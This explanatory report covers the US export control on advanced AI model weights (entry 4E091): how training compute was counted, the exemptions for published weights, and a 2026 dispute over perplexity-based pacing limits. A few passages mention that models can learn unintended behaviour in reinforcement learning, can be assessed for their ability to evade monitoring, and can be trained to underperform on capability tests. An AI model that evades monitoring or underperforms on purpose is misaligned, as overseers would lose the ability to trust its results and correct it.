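# Export controls on closed AI model weights and the prospects for a multilateral listing

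## Model weights and the basics of export control

Export controls are laws that require a government license to send certain goods, software or information abroad. Many cover dual-use items, such as lasers or machine tools, which have both civilian and military uses. In January 2025 the United States became the first country to add the weights of the most advanced AI models to its dual-use list. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use controls, listed them as entry 4E091 under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The legal basis for the EAR is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. Other governments could still list weights, alone or together.

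### What model weights are

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on the user's input. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created 4E091 and is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, describes how developers make a model. They first design the architecture, which is the set of operations and their arrangement, and write it into code. The outputs are largely meaningless until the developers train the model on large quantities of data. During training, an optimization algorithm checks the quality of the outputs and adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that make some operations count for more than others.

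A simple model that predicts a flat's rent from its floor area might compute rent = w₁ × area + w₂. Training finds the values of w₁ and w₂ that best fit a set of known rents. A large language model has at least billions of these numbers, called weights, and no person chose any of them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes them as "essentially the 'knowledge' of the model".

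Model weights are stored as ordinary files. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. According to BIS, training an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. The architecture and supporting code offer little protection, because developers often document them publicly and outsiders can reverse engineer them more easily than they can train new weights. Someone who obtains the file, knows the architecture and has the hardware to run the model (far less than training took) therefore has the same model as its developer. The developer cannot get the copy back, and its holder can remove safeguards, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping to build a biological weapon, more easily than an outside user could. BIS concluded that a single diversion could be enough, because further copies would be hard to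 stop.

How much this matters in practice depends on how the developer releases the model. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights private, and customers usually reach the model through an API, a connection over which they send prompts to a hosted model and receive its outputs. The developer can refuse a request, block a customer or switch the model off. Closed weights may still cross borders. BIS noted that US developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and train them further. BIS saw benefits in this, including safety research by small independent groups and translation applications by small firms. An open-weight model can also be offered through an API, by its developer or by anyone who has downloaded the weights.

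The AI Diffusion Rule relied on the difference between transferring a model's weights and giving access to the model over an API. BIS wanted to restrict the movement of closed weights while leaving foreign users free to use the same models remotely.

### How a dual-use control works

The US dual-use list is the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes an item, often by technical parameters such as speed or precision, and gives the reasons for controlling it and the resulting license requirements. Each entry also has a number, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read the number.

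BIS gave model weights the classification number 4E091. The first digit indicates one of ten categories, from 0 for nuclear items to 9 for aerospace, and 4 stands for computers. The letter indicates the type of item. A, B and C cover goods, with A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, and C for materials. D is software and E is technology, which in this field means information. SIPRI quotes the definition used internationally, "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product", which covers blueprints, manuals and technical assistance. Software and technology entries are usually tied to a controlled good. For example, a machine tool appears under B, the program written to run it under D, and the know-how for building it under E. Model weights were not tied to a controlled good in this way, and BIS placed them under technology.

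The last three digits of 4E091 are less helpful. Numbers from 000 to 099 normally indicate control for national security reasons, but BIS controlled 4E091 for regional stability and, for Iran, Syria and North Korea, also for anti-terrorism. Controls that the United States applies alone often have 99 in their numbers, as in 2B991, but 4E091 did not, even though it was also a unilateral control.

Whether an exporter needs a license depends on both the entry and the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) illustrates this with an invented entry, 2A000, which controls an item for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. An exporter wants to send one of these items, worth $10,000, to Chad. The exporter checks the Country Chart, a table of countries and reasons for control in which an X means that a license is required. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column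 but none in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a license unless a license exception applies. An exception is a standing permission to export without an individual license if the transaction meets stated conditions. The exception for low-value shipments does not apply here because its limit for this entry is $5,000. Another exception is available, but the exporter has to check its conditions. If the transaction does not meet them, the exporter must apply to BIS, which decides under a published review policy, such as a presumption of approval or denial. Some entries bypass the chart and refer to a license requirement elsewhere in the regulations. 4E091 did this, and the requirement covered every destination in the world.

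Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list fall into a residual class called EAR99, and exporters can ship most of them without a license. The main limit is the catch-all control, which requires a license because of the end use or end user, whatever the item is. According to SIPRI, such controls generally cover unlisted software and technology bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. A developer who sent closed weights to a foreign chemical weapons program would therefore need a license even if no list mentioned AI. Only a list entry, however, brings every transfer of a sensitive item before a licensing officer.

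### When sending a file is an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so transferring a file abroad counts.

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a closed-weight model and uploads a copy of the weights to its server in Toronto. That upload is an export to Canada. If the Toronto office then sends the file to a data center in Singapore, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the data center passes the file to a different Singaporean firm, that is an in-country transfer, a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country.

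The engineer can also export the weights without anything leaving the building. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian citizen on a work visa opens the file in the company's San Francisco office, the company has made a deemed export to India. The rule covers technology, the category in which BIS had put weights, but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. However, BIS exempted deemed exports from the license requirement of 4E091 when the foreign person worked for a company headquartered in the United States or in one of a list of partner destinations. An American company would therefore not have needed a license under that entry to let its Indian employee open the file.

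Under an exception for encrypted files, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The company could keep an encrypted backup in Toronto on these terms, but knowingly giving someone there the key would require the same authorization as giving them the weights. Since a server ordinarily has to decrypt weights to run the model, the exception is more useful for storage than for serving customers.

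The Toronto upload may not need a license, even though it counts as an export. To find out, the company has to check the control list entry, the destination and the recipient. If it doesn't, authorities may have trouble noticing. According to SIPRI, they can detect transfers of this kind much less easily than physical shipments and have to rely on methods such as audits with digital forensics. SIPRI adds that some companies and researchers may not realize they are exporters.

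### The four supplier regimes

Governments that control dual-use exports draw much of their lists from four supplier regimes, informal groups of exporting states that agree on common lists. Brockmann and Héau describe all four in *The multilateral export control regimes* and count their participants at the end of 2023.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use goods, software and technology. In 1996 it succeeded CoCom, the committee through which Western states restricted exports to the Eastern bloc, and it has 42 participating states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material and equipment, along with related software, technology and dual-use items. Seven supplier states founded it after India's first nuclear test in 1974, and it has grown to 48 participating governments. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones that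 can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the goods and know-how used to make them. The G7 created it in 1987, and it has 35 members. The Australia Group covers materials, equipment, software and technology that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. Australia initiated it in 1985, after a United Nations investigation traced ingredients of the chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War to Western suppliers, and it has 43 participants, including the European Union.

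The regimes adopt their lists by consensus, and the lists are politically rather than legally binding. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes that regime as a voluntary association with no treaty and no formal way to enforce compliance. If Wassenaar listed model weights, developers would have no new duty until their own governments put the entry into national law. A government can also control an item before a regime lists it, as the United States did with model weights under 4E091.

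Both the regimes' lists and national law generally exempt public information. The EAR do not apply to most "published" technology and software, which roughly means technology and software available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. 4E091 expressly excluded published weights.

### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

- January 15, 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained 4E091. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives January 13 as the date on which the rule took effect and May 15 as the date from which exporters had to comply with most of it.
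- May 13, 2025: The Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts. BIS said that it would not enforce the rule.
- November 19, 2025: Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether that press release was itself a rule in the legal sense.
- February 26, 2026: BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026).
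- March 13, 2026: BIS withdrew that draft, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).
- June 12, 2026: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic by letter not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The order extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reported. Anthropic suspended access to both models.
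- June 30, 2026: The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported.
- November 15, 2026: BIS announced an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).
- November 19, 2026: The interim final rule took effect. It removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

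## What the January 2025 control list entry covered

The heading of 4E091 reads "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" BIS put "parameters" and "operations" in quotation marks because it defined them in technical notes under the heading. "Operations" is the more difficult term.

BIS defined parameters as any values that a model learns during training, also known as model weights, and gave network weights and biases as examples. A bias is a learned number that the model adds rather than multiplies by, like w₂ in the rent formula. The definition leaves out what people write themselves, such as the architecture and the training code, so a developer would not have needed a license under this entry to send a covered model's architecture abroad.

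BIS wrote "more than" 10^26 operations in its introduction to the rule but "or more" in the heading, which is the part that went into the control list. The mismatch is harmless because no developer will use exactly 10^26 operations.

### Counting training operations

BIS counted the mathematical operations in pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and in any later training, such as fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples. It did not count data collection and curation. Developers had to include every step of the training process "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This suggests that the count depended on the mathematics of the model and not on how efficiently the chips carried it out, so time a cluster spent idle would not have changed the count.

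BIS illustrated the method with a single layer of a model that has I input neurons and O output neurons. Every input connects to every output, and each connection has one weight, so the layer has N = I × O weights. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights.

In the forward pass, the model turns an input into an output. For each weight it does one multiplication and adds the product to a running total, which makes 2N operations, or 12 in the small layer. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works out how to change the weights. At each connection it has to find how much the error depends on that weight, and also how much of the error to pass back to the neuron on the input side. Both take a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass costs 4N operations, or 24. Together the passes cost 6N for each data point, and for D data points:

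training operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, a data point is a token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold of 10^26. With 45 trillion tokens, the total is 1.08 × 10^26, just above it. The total reaches the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens. Only the weights from the larger run would have fallen under 4E091, although users would struggle to tell the two models apart.

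The formula fits models that use all their weights on every token. Many large models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their weights on each token, and BIS gave no example of one. Because BIS asked for the operations that training required, N most naturally means the number of weights used per token. A model with a trillion weights that uses 100 billion of them per token and is trained on 40 trillion tokens comes to 2.4 × 10^25 operations on this reading, and 2.4 × 10^26 if all its weights are counted.

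The compute used in reinforcement learning, which BIS did not mention by name, is harder to count. In this kind of training, the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Adjusting the weights is plainly "subsequent training" and takes 6N operations per token. Generating the answers takes another 2N per token, but a developer could argue that this is data collection, which BIS excluded. If the model generates ten tokens for every one used in training, the count per training token is 26N with generation included and 6N without it.

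Later changes to a finished model did not take it off the list. Fine-tuning only adds to the count. BIS also stated that a covered model made abroad remained covered after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to shrink the file), according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the text.

### Data from another model

A developer can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one through distillation, in which the large model (the teacher) writes training text for the smaller one (the student). If BIS had counted only the operations used to train the student, developers could have used distillation to produce strong models with low counts.

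BIS therefore added Technical Note 3, which applied if more than ten percent of the student's training operations involved unpublished data generated by a single model. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate the data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add all the operations used to train the teacher. Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of a teacher counted as the same model.

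Suppose a student has 100 billion parameters and trains on about 33 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^25 operations. An unpublished teacher wrote 30 percent of those tokens, or 10 trillion. The teacher has 500 billion parameters, and its own training took 9 × 10^25 operations. If the student sees every token once, 30 percent of the data is also 30 percent of the operations, well over the trigger. Writing takes only forward passes, so the teacher spent 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 operations on the text. The student's total is 1.2 × 10^26, and 4E091 covers it. Small changes to the facts give a different result:

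| Facts | Operations counted | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 × 10^25 + 1 × 10^25 + 9 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Teacher's weights are published | 2 × 10^25 + 1 × 10^25 = 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Teacher's text is published | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| Teacher's text accounts for 9 percent of operations | 2 × 10^25 | No |

The teacher model in this case is below the training-compute threshold, so its developer could have sent it abroad without a license under 4E091 but would have needed one for the smaller student model.

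The trigger is based on operations, so text counts each time the student trains on it. If a teacher's text makes up 5 percent of the data, but the student trains on it three times and on everything else once, it accounts for almost 14 percent of the operations and the clause applies.

If a model had several unpublished teacher models, the developer had to add only the training operations of the largest. No operation counted twice. If model A helped to train B and C, and both then helped to train D, A's training operations counted once in D's total. BIS was less clear about whether two teachers at 6 percent each would together trigger the clause. A developer who bought the text through another company's API might also have been unable to calculate the total, since companies often keep their training figures secret.

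### Why BIS chose operations, and why 10^26

BIS called the number of operations used in training, or compute, "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on compute, the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. Researchers disagree about whether extra parameters or extra data help more, but according to BIS they generally agree that more compute goes with better performance for a fixed architecture. Developers also set a compute budget before training starts, so a company could have known months in advance that it was making a controlled item. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

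BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because it thought it could still control models of that size. Some smaller models had shown "concerning capabilities", but BIS expected controls on them to be ineffective because their weights were already stored on servers around the world and foreign developers offered models of the same size. Government experts agreed that the next generation, at 10^26, would make it significantly easier to threaten US security. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. It also believed that nobody could train at this scale without advanced chips, which it controlled separately. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model so that the threshold could rise over time.

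These are sensible reasons for setting a threshold somewhere near the January 2025 frontier. They don't show that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 training operations, and BIS did not argue that it does.

### How well operations track capability

The agreement that BIS cited holds "given a fixed model architecture", but developers keep changing their architectures and methods. BIS acknowledged the effect of these changes when it compared open and closed models, writing that developers of closed models had proprietary advances that gave them more capability from the same computing resources.

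Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, give a rough idea of how well benchmark scores indicate training operations. When a developer does not disclose enough to calculate a model's training operations, Epoch estimates them from its benchmark scores. Epoch tested this method on several models with known figures, hiding each figure in turn and estimating it from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. With an error of 2.2, a model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations can score like a typical model at the threshold. The sample was small and benchmarks are noisy, but the scores seem much better for separating models that differ tenfold in training operations than for sorting those near the threshold.

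Efficiency also improves with time. Each year a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations, which loosens a fixed threshold. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a staff member of the evaluation group METR who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Reinforcement learning makes the proxy even less reliable. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index and found that the best score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with a growing focus on reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The timing alone does not prove the cause, but a comparison of two OpenAI models gives more direct evidence. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*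 (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

BIS's definition would have counted at least part of that reinforcement learning, but it is quite possible that o3's total stayed below the threshold. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 operations and thinks it likely that o3 builds on a model at least as capable. If o3 started from that figure, OpenAI would have had to use a further 6.2 × 10^25 operations, 1.6 times all the earlier training, for 4E091 to cover it.

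Distillation is a smaller gap because of Technical Note 3. A model trained on a published teacher model's outputs could still gain a lot of ability with few counted operations, but anyone abroad could download that teacher anyway. The ten percent allowance is harder to defend because it lets a private teacher model generate up to 4 trillion tokens of a 40-trillion-token training run without adding to the operation count.

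The count excluded everything that happens after training. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they have more time to work, so the same file of weights can be more or less capable depending on how much computing its holder can afford. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), a working draft dated twelve days after BIS published the rule, argued that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were relying largely on the assumption that bigger pre-training runs were the path to better AI. It cited growing evidence that pre-training was "hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. OpenAI's own figures show pre-training improving steeply again in 2026, but reasoning at the time of use has stayed, and no threshold for training operations can account for it. BIS's chip controls partly addressed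 this, since a foreign holder of the weights would still need hardware to run the model for long.

### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI has a list, running to about mid-2025, of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. Only two have an estimate above 10^26. Epoch estimates 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and grades that figure as high-precision, because it could use the training time and the available hardware. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, which it calls speculative, with a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 comes next among the leading closed models, at 6.4 × 10^25. So around the time exporters would have had to start complying, 4E091 covered one publicly known model and perhaps a second.

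The number was likely to grow quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. To get there, Epoch extended the trend in the size of the largest training run, which had been growing 4.6-fold a year, and assumed that developers would spread computing power across their models much as they had in the past. It also ran a conservative scenario, in which investment soon levels off, and an aggressive one, in which a single cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030:

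| Scenario | Models above 10^26, start of 2027 | Models above 10^26, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

An eightfold range is wide for a date less than two years away, and developers have not disclosed enough to narrow it much. The upward trend is much less uncertain. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, it would be about 7.5 × 10^27 operations in December 2026, some 75 times the threshold.

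Epoch AI's count also differs from the set of models that BIS would have had to license. Epoch counts only notable, publicly known models with a new training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from it, count as one. Under 4E091, each fine-tuned version of a closed model above the threshold was a controlled item, and so was a model that its developer had never announced. Epoch's count does include open-weight models, which BIS exempted. Epoch concluded that any regulator using such a threshold would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

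### Testing capability instead

A regulator could test the finished model's capabilities directly instead of using the proxy, for instance by measuring how much it helps a novice with a biological weapon or whether it can break into a secured network. The results would reflect gains from better algorithms, reinforcement learning and distillation. BIS used a version of this idea when it exempted closed models that had fallen behind, relying on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".

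A capability test has practical problems as the main criterion for a control. A developer can calculate training operations from its own plans, but it has to train the model before anyone can test it. By then the weights may already be on servers in several countries. The score also depends on how the tester runs the model, including how long it may reason and which tools it has, so the entry would need to specify these conditions. A developer who wanted to avoid a license could train the model to do badly on the test. Many benchmarks have also become obsolete in the last few years, as Lorica notes, so an entry that named specific benchmarks would need frequent revision.

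A government could combine the approaches, using the number of training operations to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which ones to license. The imprecision of the count would then matter less, provided the threshold was low enough to catch efficient models.

### The perplexity dispute of late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that falls between counting operations and testing capability. The proposal was part of a debate about whether leading developers should slow down together, an idea known as pacing, and was unrelated to exports. But like BIS, the participants wanted a number that tracks how powerful a model is and that competitors would accept.

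OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average. Lower values of both are better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

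OpenAI published its own scores with the proposal. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability for the right token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 percent. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay behind each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called a week later for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

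Perplexity has a clear advantage over a count of operations because it falls when a developer pre-trains a model more efficiently, even if the number of operations stays the same. For this reason, the METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes considered it "directionally much better than just compute".

The main weakness of a limit on loss is that it covers only pre-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he also published Anthropic's own loss curve. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), his examples were OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore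 have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. 4E091 was better designed on this point because BIS also counted later training.

Kaplan also thought that a limit on pre-training would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where he saw a greater risk that models learn unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan wanted developers to track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

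His remaining objection was that developers could deliberately worsen their loss figure without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately crude example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice this at once, but subtler tricks probably exist, and it may be unclear whether some changes to the training method count as tricks.

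Even honest figures are hard to compare between companies, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.9, while another splits it into 200 and has 1.125. Both have a total of 225 for the passage, so they predicted it equally well, but the second looks much worse. Dividing the total by the number of characters solves this, but the figures still depend on the choice of text. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, according to the German site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Larsen and colleagues believe a reasonable third party could put together a shared dataset fairly easily.

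*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate, either. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 0.6, so the right token is always its top choice. Its perplexity is 1.67. A second model gives the right token 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and 0.3 in the tenth, where it ranks a wrong token higher. The second model makes more mistakes, but its perplexity is only 1.24 because it gives the right token a higher probability in the other nine cases.

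Pachocki had himself listed among the challenges that companies are hard to compare and that the proposal neglects progress outside pre-training. Larsen and colleagues still supported the proposal as a start, with a reasonable third party to judge compliance, though they preferred other ways of slowing development. They noted that Pachocki had not said who would be the judge. Under an export control, the licensing agency could do it, because it can demand records and punish false statements. But the agency would need secret test text that no developer had trained on, and it would have to run the test on each company's unreleased models. By contrast, 4E091 only required a developer to multiply three numbers, at least in the simple case.

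## The exemption for published weights

A model with published weights was exempt from 4E091, however many operations its training had used. Some closed models were also exempt. A company did not need a license for a closed model built on a published one if it added only a limited amount of training. Any other closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. BIS put these exemptions into two notes under the entry.

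### What counts as published

Note 1 excludes weights that are "published" as defined in section 734.7(a) of the EAR. Unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and posting on public internet sites. Some encryption software and ready-to-use files for making firearms remain controlled even when anyone can download them, but neither exception mentions weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) adopted the current wording by rule and described it as substantially the same as the definitions in the four supplier regimes.

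Weights on a public website that anyone may download and pass on clearly meet this test. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* takes the same view of the foundation's open source software. Gated downloads, where a user must fill in a form or wait for approval, are less clear. The closest official guidance is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Its questions and answers are about theses, conferences and factory tours, so they apply to weights only by analogy.

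Under that guidance, a library that controls access for physical security is still open to the public. A download form that collects a name and an email address and then gives everyone access is therefore probably harmless, but approval at the developer's discretion is riskier. A conference can select attendees by technical competence and still be open, as long as all technically qualified people are eligible and may take notes. A factory tour has to be open to everyone, including the company's competitors. A developer that turned away rivals, or applicants from certain countries, would probably not have published its weights.

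Whether weights released under a restrictive license qualify for the exemption depends on whether recipients may pass the file on. A license that forbids military use but lets anyone share the weights seems to meet this test, while one that forbids sharing seems to fail it. However, BIS does not count copyright as a restriction on dissemination, and a developer could argue that it is only reserving the right to make copies, as a book publisher does. That argument gets weaker if recipients must sign a contract that keeps the file within an approved group.

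The act of publishing needs no license either. BIS says in the same guidance that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". A US developer could have uploaded a model far above 10^26 to a public site hosted abroad without a license, but sending a private copy to a foreign cloud company a week earlier would normally have required one. Offering the model through an API does not publish the weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API first and promised the weights for later, as the blogger Willison (2026) noted, so the model was closed-weight until Moonshot posted them.

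The definition of "published" leaves the status of leaked information unclear. A commenter on the draft of the 2016 rule told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the wording did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and replied that other laws deal with such cases. If a thief had posted a company's weights on a public site, the company could have argued that the weights were now published and that it no longer needed a license to export its own copies.

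### Models built on published ones

A company that downloads an open-weight model often trains it further without publishing the new weights. The new model's operation count includes the training of the original. Suppose the original took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and a translation company added 10^22. Without a further exemption, 4E091 would have covered the translation model, even though almost all of those operations were used to train the original, which anyone could download.

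Note 1 therefore also exempted models "derived from" published ones, up to a limit on the added training. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a figure defined in Note 2, whichever was higher. The Note 2 figure, F for short, is roughly the number of operations needed to match the best published model. In symbols:

limit on added training = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × F

The two amounts are equal when F is 10^26, because a quarter of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25. Below that point the fixed amount applies, and above it the percentage does. If F is 3 × 10^26, a company can add 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

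In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25 operations, but the entry itself gives 2.5 × 10^25. The entry governs, since the introduction only explains it. The difference could have mattered to a developer. Suppose the best open-weight model was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, so that F is 8 × 10^25. A company trains it further with 2.2 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26. The derived model is exempt under the entry but would not be under the introduction. The entry's number fits the rest of the design better, because it is exactly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. The lower number may be left over from an earlier draft.

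The entry did not define "derived". A model made by fine-tuning published weights clearly qualifies. A model trained from scratch on text that a published model generated is harder to classify, because it inherits abilities but no weights.

### Closed models behind the best open one

Note 2 exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a threshold, F, even if they had no connection to a published model. BIS defined F as the number of operations needed, "based on the most efficient 'published' methods", to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, as measured by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. F is thus an estimate of how many operations a competent developer would need, and it can differ from the number used to train the best open-weight model.

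As long as F stayed below 10^26, Note 2 freed nothing, because models of that size were already outside the entry. This was the position in January 2025. Above 10^26, F replaced the threshold for closed models. If F had been 3 × 10^26, the rules would have worked like this:

| Closed model | Total operations | License needed under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch with 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | No, it is below F |
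| Trained from scratch with 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Published model of 3 × 10^26, plus 7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^26 | No, the added training is within the limit |
| Published model of 3 × 10^26, plus 8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Published model of 1.5 × 10^26, plus 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | No, the total is below F |

The answers assume that no license exception applies. In the last row, the company exceeded the limit on added training but did not need it.

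F could rise but not fall. BIS added that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that exporters could rely on it. Otherwise a model that was exempt in March might need a license in June because somebody had published a better training method. But the rule also makes F a less accurate measure of capability as training methods improve. Suppose F is 3 × 10^26 and a new published method halves the operations needed for any given result. Matching the best published model now takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but F remains 3 × 10^26. A closed developer who uses the new method with 2.9 × 10^26 operations gets an exempt model that is well ahead of anything published and would previously have taken 5.8 × 10^26.

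The introduction to the rule describes a different exemption from the one in the entry, covering closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model. The entry's exemption depends only on the number of operations, so it would be better for a developer with efficient private methods, while the introduction's version would be better for one who wasted computing power on a weak model.

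An exporter could ask BIS to classify a model or classify it alone, relying on guidance from BIS or on any technical opinions published by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. *The Parting Blow*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warned that self-classification might be difficult for exporters. The firm's summary calculates the 25 percent from the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. That number would be easier to look up than F, but the entry does not use it.

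### Why BIS exempted published weights

BIS exempted published weights for several reasons, some of which depended on the state of the technology in January 2025. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also decided that "for now" the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. Published weights help small companies and research groups, and they let governments and independent researchers examine a model's dangers and prepare defenses. Only the developer, those who negotiate access and anyone who steals the weights can use a closed model's full capabilities.

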